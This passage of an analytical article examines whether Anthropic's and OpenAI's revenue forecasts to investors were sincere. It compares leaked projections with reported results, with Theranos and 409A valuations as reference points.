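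Large investors had more information. In September, before the public filing, The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026) reported a forecast that Anthropic had given privately. Wang, whose sources supplied the 2028 projection in August, wrote that the analyst day had not yet happened. According to Stanciuc, Goldman's analysts had by November briefed a potential investor on their own forecast of 2030 revenue, with $586 billion from business customers and about $100 billion from everyone else.

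The information Anthropic showed the analysts isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of Goldman's forecast came from the company. Goldman's figures may be higher because its analysts disagreed with Anthropic's managers, or because the managers had raised their own numbers since August.

The missing forecast is poor evidence that Anthropic's managers doubted it, because any sensible lawyer would have advised them to leave it out even if they were certain of it.

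Growth had slowed in the third quarter, and some critics accused the company of hiding this because it filed the prospectus 26 days after the quarter ended, without full accounts for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company hadn't had time to prepare the accounts and expected them in the next amendment. The website showed that quarter's revenue before the shares went on sale, which supports his explanation.

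### Theranos's two sets of numbers

Theranos was a Californian start-up that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In February 2014 the hedge fund Partner Fund Management (PFM) invested about $96 million in it at a $9 billion valuation. PFM later sued, and its lawyers questioned Theranos's controller, Danise Yam, under oath. Yam had given different projections from those PFM saw to Aranca, a firm that Theranos paid to value its employees' stock options. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, published both sets in his book *Bad Blood* (2018).

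| | Shown to PFM | Given to the valuation firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 revenue | $261 million | $50 million |
| 2014 profit | $165 million | $35 million |
| 2015 revenue | $1.68 billion | $134 million |
| 2015 profit | $1.08 billion | $100 million |

Theranos gave the investor a 2015 revenue figure more than twelve times the one it gave the valuer. If it presented both as what it expected, at least one was insincere. The lower figures weren't necessarily honest either. The SEC found that Theranos earned little more than $100,000 in 2014, so even the valuer's figure for that year was about 500 times too high.

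At the 2021 criminal trial of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes, prosecutors showed the jury projections of $140 million for 2014 and $990 million for 2015 that had gone to other investors, and Yam testified that she hadn't prepared them. In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against investors, one of them over PFM's investment.

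Her lawyers had argued that she sincerely believed in the company. Good faith is a defence to fraud, but only if the defendant believed what they told investors. Courts don't excuse a lie just because the speaker expected everyone to make money. The same would apply to a lab executive who was sure that AI would transform the economy but gave investors a 2028 figure she didn't believe.

The projections were only part of the case against Holmes. Prosecutors also had evidence of false statements about the present, including reports that carried drug companies' logos without permission and claims that the military was using the machines. A jury doesn't explain which evidence persuaded it, so nobody knows whether it would have convicted her on the projections alone.

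### Option valuations as evidence about a lab

A routine valuation exposed the gap at Theranos. Under Section 409A of the American tax code, an employee can owe tax early, plus a 20% penalty, if her options let her buy shares for less than they were worth on the day the company granted the options. A private company's shares have no market price, so most private companies that grant options hire an independent firm to value their shares at least once a year, and again after a big change such as a funding round. Lawyers call the result a *409A valuation*.

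The valuer often asks for management's projections. A low valuation lets staff buy shares cheaply, which helps the company recruit, so managers have a reason to show the valuer a low forecast and investors a high one. The projections given to the valuer would therefore be good evidence about a lab, since what its managers really expect is probably somewhere between the two forecasts.

If a lab showed investors $100 billion for some future year and gave its valuer $95 billion for the same year in the same month, it would have little room to overstate or understate what it expected. If it gave the valuer $30 billion, the gap would need explaining, though the explanation might be innocent. For example, investors may have seen the best case and the valuer the base case, or the lab may have won a huge customer between the two forecasts.

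The method is weaker at companies that raise money as often as the labs do. A valuer can work backward from the price investors paid in the latest round, adjusting for the better rights that investors' shares usually have over employees' shares. She may then give the projections little weight, and managers may put little effort into them. She would still normally keep a dated copy of the projections in her files, which outsiders don't have for any forecast the labs have leaked.

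Companies rarely publish these files. Some information about Anthropic's may become public soon, because the SEC often asks companies that are about to go public how they valued the shares they gave their staff. The SEC publishes its correspondence with them no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so Anthropic's would appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of their answers confidential, and the letters might not mention revenue projections. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since the listing, so it no longer needs a 409A valuation.

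### What a lawsuit can and can't uncover

Managers' emails, drafts and board papers usually come out in *discovery*, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. The 1995 act that created the safe harbor also made this stage harder to reach. An investor suing under federal securities law must first describe facts that point strongly to an intent to deceive, and discovery normally stops while the judge decides whether she has done so. Without a leaked document or a former employee willing to talk, she may never see the company's files. PFM, by contrast, sued Theranos in a Delaware state court. Many cases that the judge allows to proceed end in a settlement, with no finding about what anyone believed.

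Discovery is good at exposing a knowing lie, such as an email in which a finance chief calls the investor forecast a fantasy. It is much less useful when executives have persuaded themselves. If a chief executive talked herself into believing a $70 billion forecast before the first meeting, she will have used the same figure in her emails. The omission test in *Omnicare* might apply to her if her staff had told her something else, but only if she had put the forecast in a document or pitch that left out what they told her.

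No American court has yet decided whether an AI lab believed a revenue forecast it showed investors. Prosecutors have pursued AI start-ups mainly over claims about the present. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted software development, came closer to a dispute about forecasts. According to press reports in 2025, it told lenders to expect about $220 million of revenue for 2024, then cut the figure to about $55 million. The company collapsed that May, and prosecutors in New York asked for its financial records. By then 2024 was over, so investigators could compare the forecast with actual sales.

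## How have the labs' earlier targets turned out?

Outsiders can check without a lawsuit whether a forecast came true. Forecasts from both labs have been leaking since 2024, and the labs have now reported revenue for part of the period those forecasts covered.

### The forecasts and the results

The table below shows Anthropic's forecasts in billions of dollars. Reading down a column shows how the forecast for that year changed.

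| When the forecast became public | Case | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Base | 2.2 | | 12 | | |
| Early 2025 | Best | 4 | | 34.5 | | |
| November 2025 | Best | 4.7 | 15.2 | 38.9 | 70 | |
| January 2026 | Best for 2026, unclear after that | | 18 | 55 | | 148 |
| August 2026 | Unclear | | | | 190–200 | |
| Actual revenue | | 4.6 | 33.2 by the end of September | | | |

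Most of the early 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. The November figures come from The Decoder and were probably several months old when it printed them. The Information reported that the January forecast for 2026 was 20% higher than the previous summer's. The increase from November's $15.2 billion to January's $18 billion is close to that, at 18%, so the November figures probably date from that summer. The $55 billion forecast for 2027 is then likely to be a best case too, like the $38.9 billion it replaced.

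Reports of OpenAI's forecasts rarely specify the case.

| When the forecast became public | Case | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Unclear | | | | 100 | |
| Early 2025 | Goal | 13 | | | | |
| April 2025 | Unclear | | | | 129 | |
| Autumn 2025 | Unclear | | | 100 | | 200 |
| 2026 | Unclear | | | | | 284 |
| Later in 2026 | Unclear | | | | | 350 |
| Actual revenue | | 13 | 10 in the third quarter | | | |

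The New York Times first published the 2024 forecast, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). The latest result comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The $350 billion in this table and the $148 billion in Anthropic's table are less well documented than the other figures.

So far 2025 is the only forecast year that has ended. Anthropic's revenue that year was more than twice its base case and about 15% above its original best case. It fell 2% short of the later best case, which Anthropic probably made when half the year was already over. OpenAI hit its goal almost exactly. Some of its revenue may have come from SoftBank, an OpenAI investor that had promised to buy $3 billion of its products a year from 2025. The Information predicted in mid-2025 that OpenAI would reach the goal even without SoftBank's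 money.

### Anthropic's best case for 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic projected revenue of as much as $18 billion for the year. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that it took in $33.2 billion by the end of September, 84% more than its highest projection for the full year.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year and $16.956 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic must therefore have passed the best-case forecast of $18 billion in the first half of July. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, or 2.8 times that forecast.

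The managers who made the forecast knew that the run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If a run rate rises smoothly from a to b over a year, revenue for that year is

(b − a) / ln(b/a)

Anthropic's best case of $18 billion in revenue implied a run rate of about $32 billion by the end of December 2026. On April 6, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion (statement collected in Willison, 2026). Nearly all the growth in its best case for the year had happened in just over three months.

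You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became much more useful around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In January the managers had the model but had seen very little of the spending that followed. Much of that spending came from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

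This result doesn't prove that the managers believed the $18 billion. They could have privately expected only $12 billion even in a very good year, and raised the figure by half to impress investors. Investors couldn't have detected that exaggeration from actual sales. The managers could also have expected far more than $18 billion and kept quiet about it, but a company about to raise money has little reason to show investors less than half of what it expects. The simplest explanation is that the growth surprised them.

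Anthropic's short-term forecasts look more deliberately cautious. In May it said that its run rate had passed $47 billion, up about $17 billion since early April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company then told investors that the run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Adding $3 billion in about two months was an easy target at that pace, and the run rate had reportedly passed $65 billion by the deadline. Because the forecast gave only a minimum, it was sincere even if the managers expected much more.

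Anthropic also beat its forecast for the second quarter of 2026. It had projected revenue of at least $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Wang. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion and operating profit was $974 million. Beating a cautious forecast gives a company good results to show investors, and by August Anthropic was telling prospective investors that revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year, according to documents described by Lipschultz and Metz (2026).

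In December 2025, Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue would probably pass OpenAI's within a year. This prediction is a better test of what he believed, because he said how likely he thought it was. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and OpenAI had $10 billion. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would raise its figure to about $14 billion, still below Anthropic's, if the effect was as large as on its October run rate.

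### Should an honest forecast keep rising?

If a forecast is its author's best estimate, she shouldn't be able to predict whether she will later raise it or lower it. Suppose a finance chief forecasts $40 billion for 2028 and is waiting for a large customer's decision. She thinks she is equally likely to forecast $50 billion or $30 billion once she hears. These average $40 billion, so her present forecast is right. If the two possibilities were $50 billion and $40 billion, her best estimate today would already be $45 billion, and by showing $40 billion she would be holding something back. In symbols,

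F₁ = E₁[F₂]

where F₁ is today's forecast, F₂ is her later forecast for the same year, and E₁ is the average over everything she now thinks might happen. The economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). A researcher collects many revisions and checks whether earlier ones predict later ones. Nordhaus found that professional forecasters tended to keep revising in the same direction, apparently because they took in news too slowly.

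The rule applies to averages, so it has to be adjusted for base cases and best cases. The invented managers thought 2028 revenue would most likely be $33 billion, would average $44 billion, and had a one-in-ten chance of reaching $70 billion. If their beliefs are accurate, results for managers in their position will average $44 billion. On average, an honest "most likely" figure would therefore rise by a third by the end of 2028, while an honest best case would fall by more than a third.

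Anthropic's best-case targets rose instead. Its target for 2027 went from $34.5 billion to $38.9 billion and then, probably, to $55 billion. Its target for 2028 went from $70 billion to about $195 billion, though the $195 billion figure may not be a best case. By January 2026 an outsider could have noticed that every revision so far had been upward and guessed that the next one would be too. Taken at face value, this suggests that Anthropic had been showing investors less revenue than it should have expected, rather than inflating its targets.

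However, most of the increase for 2028 came from higher-than-forecast sales in 2026. The November forecasts had revenue growing 4.6-fold between 2026 and 2028, or about 115% a year. If 2026 revenue is $52 billion, as Goldman's analysts expected, the August projection implies growth of about 94% a year. Anthropic seems to have lowered its expected growth rate, and to have raised the 2028 figure only because it was starting from much higher sales.

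That is mild evidence that Anthropic believes its targets. If Anthropic had applied the old growth rate to the new sales, it could have shown investors about $239 billion for 2028, and it would have had a precedent for doing so. But if the August figure is a base case, growth may look slower only because the November figures were best cases.

There is also a selection problem, since people study Anthropic's forecasts only because the company did so well. If 100 start-ups all forecast honestly, and each is equally likely to raise or lower its forecast every year, about 12 will raise it in each of the first three years. Those 12 will find it easiest to attract investors, and reporters will want to see their forecasts. Most of the companies that had to lower theirs will get much less attention.

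A lab can also pass the revision test while exaggerating. If it always shows investors 30% more than it expects, its old and new forecasts are both 30% too high, and the change between them looks normal. Investors can detect the exaggeration only by comparing forecasts with results. If luck typically moves revenue up or down by a factor of 1.8, they would need about 20 independent comparisons to tell a 30% exaggeration from bad luck. Anthropic has one completed year and most of another, and they aren't independent, because the same boom in coding affected both.

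OpenAI has also repeatedly raised its long-range forecasts. It did so even in 2026, when Fortune (2026) noted a report that the company was missing some internal targets. Better-than-planned sales explain Anthropic's increases, but explain OpenAI's less easily. OpenAI expected much of its later revenue to come from new products.

### Why one good year says little about 2030

OpenAI expected to earn $102 billion a year from advertising in ChatGPT by 2030, according to The Information. That is more than a third of the $284 billion in revenue it was forecasting for that year. It had started testing ads only in February 2026 and expected $2.4 billion from them that year. Almost all its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions when it set its $13 billion goal for 2025, so meeting that goal did not show how much advertisers would pay to reach ChatGPT's users.

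Beating the forecast for one year is also limited evidence that a lab will meet its later targets. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue and forecasts that it will double every year, reaching $320 billion in the fifth. In the first year revenue triples to $30 billion, beating the forecast by half. The lab still needs to grow by 81% a year for the next four years. If it grows by 60% a year, which is very fast for a company of that size, its revenue will reach $197 billion, 39% below the five-year forecast.

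Slower years may follow a very fast one. Growth, as You and Bye describe it, is a series of S-shaped curves, in which a new ability brings in customers quickly until most of those who want it have it. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT lifted its run rate to $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 growth slowed to threefold. Coding agents may have started another curve. If so, how far growth continues depends on what AI can do next.

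Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 47% between the second and third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The run rate then rose 14% in October, but Ehsan points out that the company warns in its prospectus of slower growth, possibly much slower.

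The 2028 projection allows for that. Anthropic would reach $195 billion in 2028 if its sales grew from their third-quarter level by about 15% a quarter, a third of the latest rate. But it would have to sustain that growth for two and a quarter years, and its quarterly growth rate had just fallen by two-thirds in three months.

A company that forecasts cautiously for the early years and ambitiously for the later ones, as the American start-ups tended to, will also beat its one-year forecasts. An investor who sees this might trust its fifth-year forecast more, even though that is the one she should treat with the most caution.

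### The public argument over the forecasts

People have argued publicly about these forecasts since at least April 2025, when OpenAI's forecast of $129 billion in revenue for 2029 leaked. The technology critic Ed Zitron accused The Information, which had reported the figure, of treating whatever OpenAI said as reasonable. The technology writer John Battelle agreed with Zitron and called the forecast "fantasy". In *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, Battelle (2025) compared it with the growth of earlier technology companies.

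| Company | Revenue at the start | Revenue five years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, from 2003 | $6.2 billion | $32.5 billion | 39% |
| Facebook, from the year before it listed | $3.7 billion | $26 billion | nearly 50% |
| Google, from 2003 | $1.5 billion | $21 billion | over 70% |
| OpenAI's forecast, from 2024 | under $4 billion | $129 billion | over 100% |

The past growth of similar companies is often a better guide to a company's future revenue than its own plans, but it has been a poor guide for the labs so far. In August 2026, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever had. They note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double their revenue in a year. The two labs' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025,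 and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Combining their figures removes the growth that Anthropic got by taking customers from OpenAI, but not the difference in accounting that makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

OpenAI was also ahead of the path that Battelle thought impossible. Doubling every year from $4 billion gives $8 billion in 2025, $16 billion in 2026 and about $128 billion in 2029. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $10 billion, up nearly 50%, apparently from the quarter before, so the second and third quarters alone brought in more than $16 billion. From there OpenAI needs to grow by about 50% a year to reach $129 billion in 2029. Facebook grew nearly that fast, though it started from less than a tenth of the revenue.

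Calling the $129 billion figure a "fantasy" now looks wrong, though OpenAI could still miss it. Battelle correctly argued that OpenAI could grow that fast only by selling advertising. OpenAI was then said to be avoiding that business, but has since made it a large part of its plans for 2030. Zitron's complaint about the reporting still has some merit, because the figure came from unnamed current and potential investors, and readers still don't know whether it was a base case or a best case.

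In mid-2025 The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati argued for believing the labs, at least for "the next couple of years". They pointed out that Anthropic's run rate had grown from $1 billion to $4 billion in about six months, and that OpenAI's had passed $10 billion. Their argument has held up best, partly because they didn't extend it to 2029 or 2030. They noted that the two labs' optimistic forecasts for 2027 added up to $85 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 the labs' combined revenue was $27 billion, a pace of $108 billion a year.

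Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further on a podcast that autumn. Ma reports him saying that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen from it. Nadella was well placed to know because Microsoft was a leading investor in OpenAI, but the investment also meant that he gained if other people believed him. His remark is also weak evidence that OpenAI's plans were accurate, because a company whose plans are honest central estimates should miss about half of them. If OpenAI beat every plan, it was either very lucky or setting its plans low. The reported misses in 2026 suggest that the run ended soon afterwards.

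When the host of the same podcast mentioned estimates that OpenAI's revenue would pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "How about '27?" To earn that much in 2027, OpenAI would have to keep increasing its sales by about 30% a quarter from their third-quarter level. Its sales had just grown faster than that, but Forlini reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's growth was stagnating. Altman also said that revenue could fall short of forecasts if OpenAI didn't get enough computing power.

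By early 2026 the sceptics had shifted from calling the forecasts impossible to calling them uninformative. In February the short seller Jim Chanos said OpenAI's projections were perhaps "just guesses". Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop showing investors long-range revenue forecasts because he couldn't see how anyone could take a 2030 figure seriously.

Anthropic's success since then supports Chanos. Its managers had better information than anyone, yet their best case for the coming year was too low by a factor of nearly three. If it had been too high by the same factor, the company would have had about $6.4 billion of revenue in 2026. People who can be that wrong about the next year can't know much about revenue five years out. But a guess can be sincere, so Chanos's remark doesn't settle whether OpenAI believed its projections.

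Peers also doubted that the forecasts were helping OpenAI much. But a few months later, bankers were using Anthropic's forecast for 2028 to price its shares, so a long-range forecast can help a lab even if investors learn very little from it.

You and Bye don't expect recent growth to last. They calculate that if the labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to put the growth rate in perspective, not as a forecast. In their own forecasts, the labs assume a slowdown much sooner. Anthropic's projection for 2028 and OpenAI's 2025 forecast for the same year add up to about $295 billion. If combined revenue tripled every year from August 2026, it would be running at about $800 billion a year by the middle of 2028.

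The 2027 forecasts won't settle the argument, because Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 nearly matched its original best case for 2027. The 2028 forecasts are a harder test, but the labs won't have full results until early 2029.

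## Do the labs plan on the same numbers they show investors?

Comparing a lab's investor forecast with an internal outlook for the same period, written in the same week, would help show whether its managers believed the forecast. The lab's later results can't show what they expected beforehand. No such pair of documents is public for any large AI lab, but in 2026 people close to OpenAI told reporters about its internal targets and the figures it gave investors, and some of these can be compared.

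### OpenAI's missed targets in early 2026

On April 27, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets in 2026, after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. According to Reuters' summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, OpenAI had also wanted ChatGPT to have 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had about 900 million in February (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told other executives that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

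Friar and Altman denied that they disagreed with each other. "This is ridiculous," they wrote in a joint email to Reuters, adding that they were "totally aligned" on buying as much computing power as they could. In the parts Reuters published, they did not say that OpenAI had met its revenue targets. On its press account, the company cited other measures, such as the growth of its coding tool, Codex. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush Securities rejected the idea that growth was weakening, and OpenAI's sales did rise quickly that summer.

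OpenAI was missing monthly targets in the same months that it was showing investors a higher long-range forecast. In February, reporters learned that it was projecting more than $280 billion of revenue for 2030, and in late March it announced that it had raised $122 billion. But a weak February is very weak evidence about revenue in 2030, and nobody reported how much OpenAI missed its targets by or what it had told those investors to expect for 2026.

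Missing a few monthly targets is also normal. Assuming the months are independent, a company with a 50% chance of hitting each target has a 50% chance of missing at least two out of three. If it sets stretch goals that it has a 25% chance of hitting, the chance of missing at least two rises to 84%.

Friar's worry is more relevant than the misses because it was about future revenue. Finance chiefs are supposed to consider what happens if revenue falls short, so she may have raised the danger while still thinking the forecast was the most likely outcome. But she is unlikely to have raised it if she thought a shortfall was almost impossible. Her remark is weak evidence that at least one senior manager privately considered the revenue uncertain enough to threaten the contracts.

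By July, Friar sounded more cheerful, at least in front of the staff. Quartz (2026) relays a partial transcript, obtained by CNBC, of a company-wide meeting where she said that annualized revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Taken literally, that is trivial, since an annualized figure covers twelve months and a quarter covers three. She probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. OpenAI has a reason to impress its employees, since it wants to keep them, so a figure from a staff meeting isn't necessarily one that managers plan on.

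### How $50 billion became $70 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion, citing people familiar with its finances. The company was then trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*), about 20 times that run rate.

Nine days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion, according to its investor documents, which made the same valuation 28 times revenue. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 8% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). These falls suggest that many shareholders had believed the higher figure.

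Both figures could be correct, because $70 billion counted sales through partners in full and $50 billion counted only OpenAI's share. Mills later explained that investors had wanted a figure calculated with Anthropic's method so they could compare the two companies, and that somebody had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to provide one. Dina (2026) collects the sources' conflicting accounts of who did it in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

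| Outlet | Who produced the $70 billion figure, according to its sources |
|---|---|
| Reuters | OpenAI, which indicated it to investors at a separate event |
| Financial Times | OpenAI's investors |
| CNN | Somebody other than OpenAI |
| The Information | One investor, after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% in three months |

The Irish Times' headline, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), matches Reuters' account. OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters, and The Information noted that the company had not disputed the earlier reports.

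If OpenAI told investors that the $70 billion was a gross figure, it was sincere, and the explanation was dropped before the figure reached the press. If it gave them the figure without that explanation, it misled them. If an investor calculated the figure independently, OpenAI made no claim, though it benefited from leaving a flattering number uncorrected for nine days while raising money.

An investor could have reached roughly $70 billion one way by starting with the run rate reported in mid-August, which was above $40 billion. Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7, for Friar's 70% growth, gives $68 billion, exactly the gross run rate given by Wheatley's source. That would have been a mistake because the August figure already included roughly half of the 70% growth, which started from about $29 billion at the end of June.

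The other way is to add a mark-up for partner sales. Early in 2026, the research firm Sacra estimated that OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion, or about $35 billion counting everything customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models (Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*). The second figure is 40% higher, and adding 40% to $50 billion gives $70 billion. This explanation fits better with what most of the sources told reporters, though it may mean that somebody reused an old ratio.

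Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable. Cloud companies keep about 16% of what customers pay for Anthropic's models through them, and those sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Using OpenAI's method would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances put the reduction at 6% to 10% in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The table applies the 8% reduction to Anthropic's run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September.

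| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $50 billion | $71 billion | $21 billion |
| Gross for both | $70 billion | $71 billion | $1 billion |
| Net for both | $50 billion | $65 billion | $15 billion |

Both comparisons are like for like, but the companies look equal on gross revenue, while Anthropic leads by almost a third on net revenue. This is because Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar customers spend through a partner, and OpenAI apparently keeps much less. According to Dina, OpenAI stopped receiving its share of Microsoft's sales around April 2026. The reports don't list which partner sales went into the $70 billion, but if Microsoft's are included, OpenAI never receives some of that money. The net figure is therefore more useful to an investor who wants to know whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

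### The forecast for the end of 2026

On October 9, the day after the $50 billion figure came out, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. According to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI shared the forecast in talks about its latest funding round and expected most of the increase to come from business customers. The company declined to comment. Rao (2026) covered the news under the headline *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. Some investors had heard in September that OpenAI was already near $70 billion, the same number it was now forecasting for December.

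Bloomberg's sources also put the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of September (华尔街见闻's *OpenAI预计到2026年底年化收入将达到700亿美元* (2026)), so the forecast probably used the net method. To meet the forecast, the run rate would have to grow by 40% in three months, or about 12% a month. That was ambitious, but it had grown by 70% or more in the previous three months, so OpenAI's managers could have believed the forecast and even thought it cautious.

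In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was still about $50 billion. One of its sources said this was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally, which implies an internal outlook of about $62.5 billion. People familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. In a statement, OpenAI said its advertising business was growing fast and cybersecurity was a promising market, but the published parts don't address the shortfall.

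The $70 billion OpenAI showed investors was for the end of December, while the $62.5 billion internal outlook from the Journal's source was for the end of November. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that OpenAI planned on less than it promised investors. If the run rate had grown by the same percentage each month, from $50 billion to $70 billion over the quarter, it would have been $62.6 billion at the end of November, almost exactly the internal outlook.

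Whether the internal outlook matches the investor forecast depends on which date the outlook was for. The table compares the outlook's $62.5 billion with the figure the investor forecast implied for each possible date.

| What the internal outlook measured | Investor forecast on the same measure | Internal outlook, compared with investor forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate at the end of November | $62.6 billion | Equal |
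| Average run rate over the quarter | $59.4 billion | 5% higher |
| Run rate at the end of December | $70 billion | 11% lower |

A source describing a disappointing November would most naturally compare it with what the company had expected by then. But *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, describes the target as the internal outlook for the quarter, which could mean the end of December. Even that reading doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone in October. If managers cut their outlook in November after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, the source saw a lower outlook than the one behind the October forecast. The 20% is also a rounded number from one person.

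On balance, OpenAI seems to have given investors about the same forecast that it used itself, and that forecast seems to have been wrong. OpenAI would have to grow by 40% in December alone to reach $70 billion. No outsider has come closer to comparing a lab's internal outlook with its investor forecast, and the result is evidence against the idea that OpenAI shows investors numbers it has privately abandoned.

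The evidence is weaker on whether anyone at OpenAI thought $70 billion was likely. Journalists retelling the Journal's report described the internal figure differently. Forlini called it "internal expectations". Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, wrote that revenue was lower than the company was "hoping for". 박 used a word for "target" in the headline and a word for "forecast" in the text. If $62.5 billion was a hope or a target, OpenAI may have set a stretch goal for its staff and then presented it to investors as what it expected to earn. The two figures would then match even though the investor forecast was inflated.

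One reason to doubt this is that investors could check the forecast within three months. OpenAI was planning a stock-market listing for 2027, so it had little to gain from a forecast that proved embarrassingly wrong before then. By December it was struggling to finish a smaller funding round of $20 billion at a reduced valuation.

### Two totals for OpenAI's computing

OpenAI has also given different audiences different figures for how much it will spend. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing by 2030, which people took at the time as a sign of restraint. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, 43% more. The Financial Times obtained the figures, and Stan (2026) compares them in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

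Stan points out that the two totals may not cover the same things, since only the July description mentions infrastructure. Other published totals vary even more. 박 reports about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade. PitchBook (2026) counts about $1.2 trillion of obligations to Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and other suppliers. *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) describes $600 billion as commitments OpenAI made in 2025, while Estrada describes the same amount as a plan. A company can plan to spend money without signing a contract for it, and its contracts can run beyond 2030, so none of these figures is necessarily wrong.

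The plan could also have grown. Between February and July, OpenAI raised its 2030 revenue forecast from $284 billion to $350 billion. If computing spending rose in proportion, $600 billion would become about $740 billion, leaving a little under $120 billion for infrastructure and anything else the February figure left out. That is plausible, although nobody outside the company knows the breakdown.

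Still, each figure suited the people who received it. Investors in February were worried that OpenAI was spending too much. A supplier in July wanted a large customer that could pay. OpenAI appeared to be both in the July presentation, which lowered the cash it expected to use by the end of 2030 to $278 billion, from about $305 billion projected in May. Spending can rise while cash use falls because partners finance much of the construction. The figures would follow the same pattern whether OpenAI had honestly changed its plans or tailored the figures to each audience, so an outsider can't tell from the pattern which happened.

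Outsiders can already nearly check one number in the July presentation, the forecast of roughly $36 billion in revenue for 2026. OpenAI started the year with a run rate of $20 billion and earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so it probably earned between $5 billion and $6.7 billion in the first. It earned $10 billion in the third, and a run rate of $50 billion would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth. The four quarters add up to between $34 billion and $36 billion, so the forecast was at most about 5% too high, even though growth stopped in the autumn.

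In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast that revenue would grow by about 77% a year from 2026 to 2030, reaching $350 billion. Researchers found a similar pattern in the forecasts of American start-ups, which predicted a realistic first year followed by very steep growth. The accuracy of the 2026 figure is therefore only weak evidence for the 2030 one.

### Altman's interviews, Anthropic and xAI

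Altman's spoken remarks have been more optimistic than OpenAI's documents. In his podcast interview, he suggested revenue of $100 billion in 2027. The Daily Upside noted that this was two years earlier than in internal documents the New York Times had seen in 2024. OpenAI had raised its investor forecasts by then, but they still didn't reach $100 billion until 2028.

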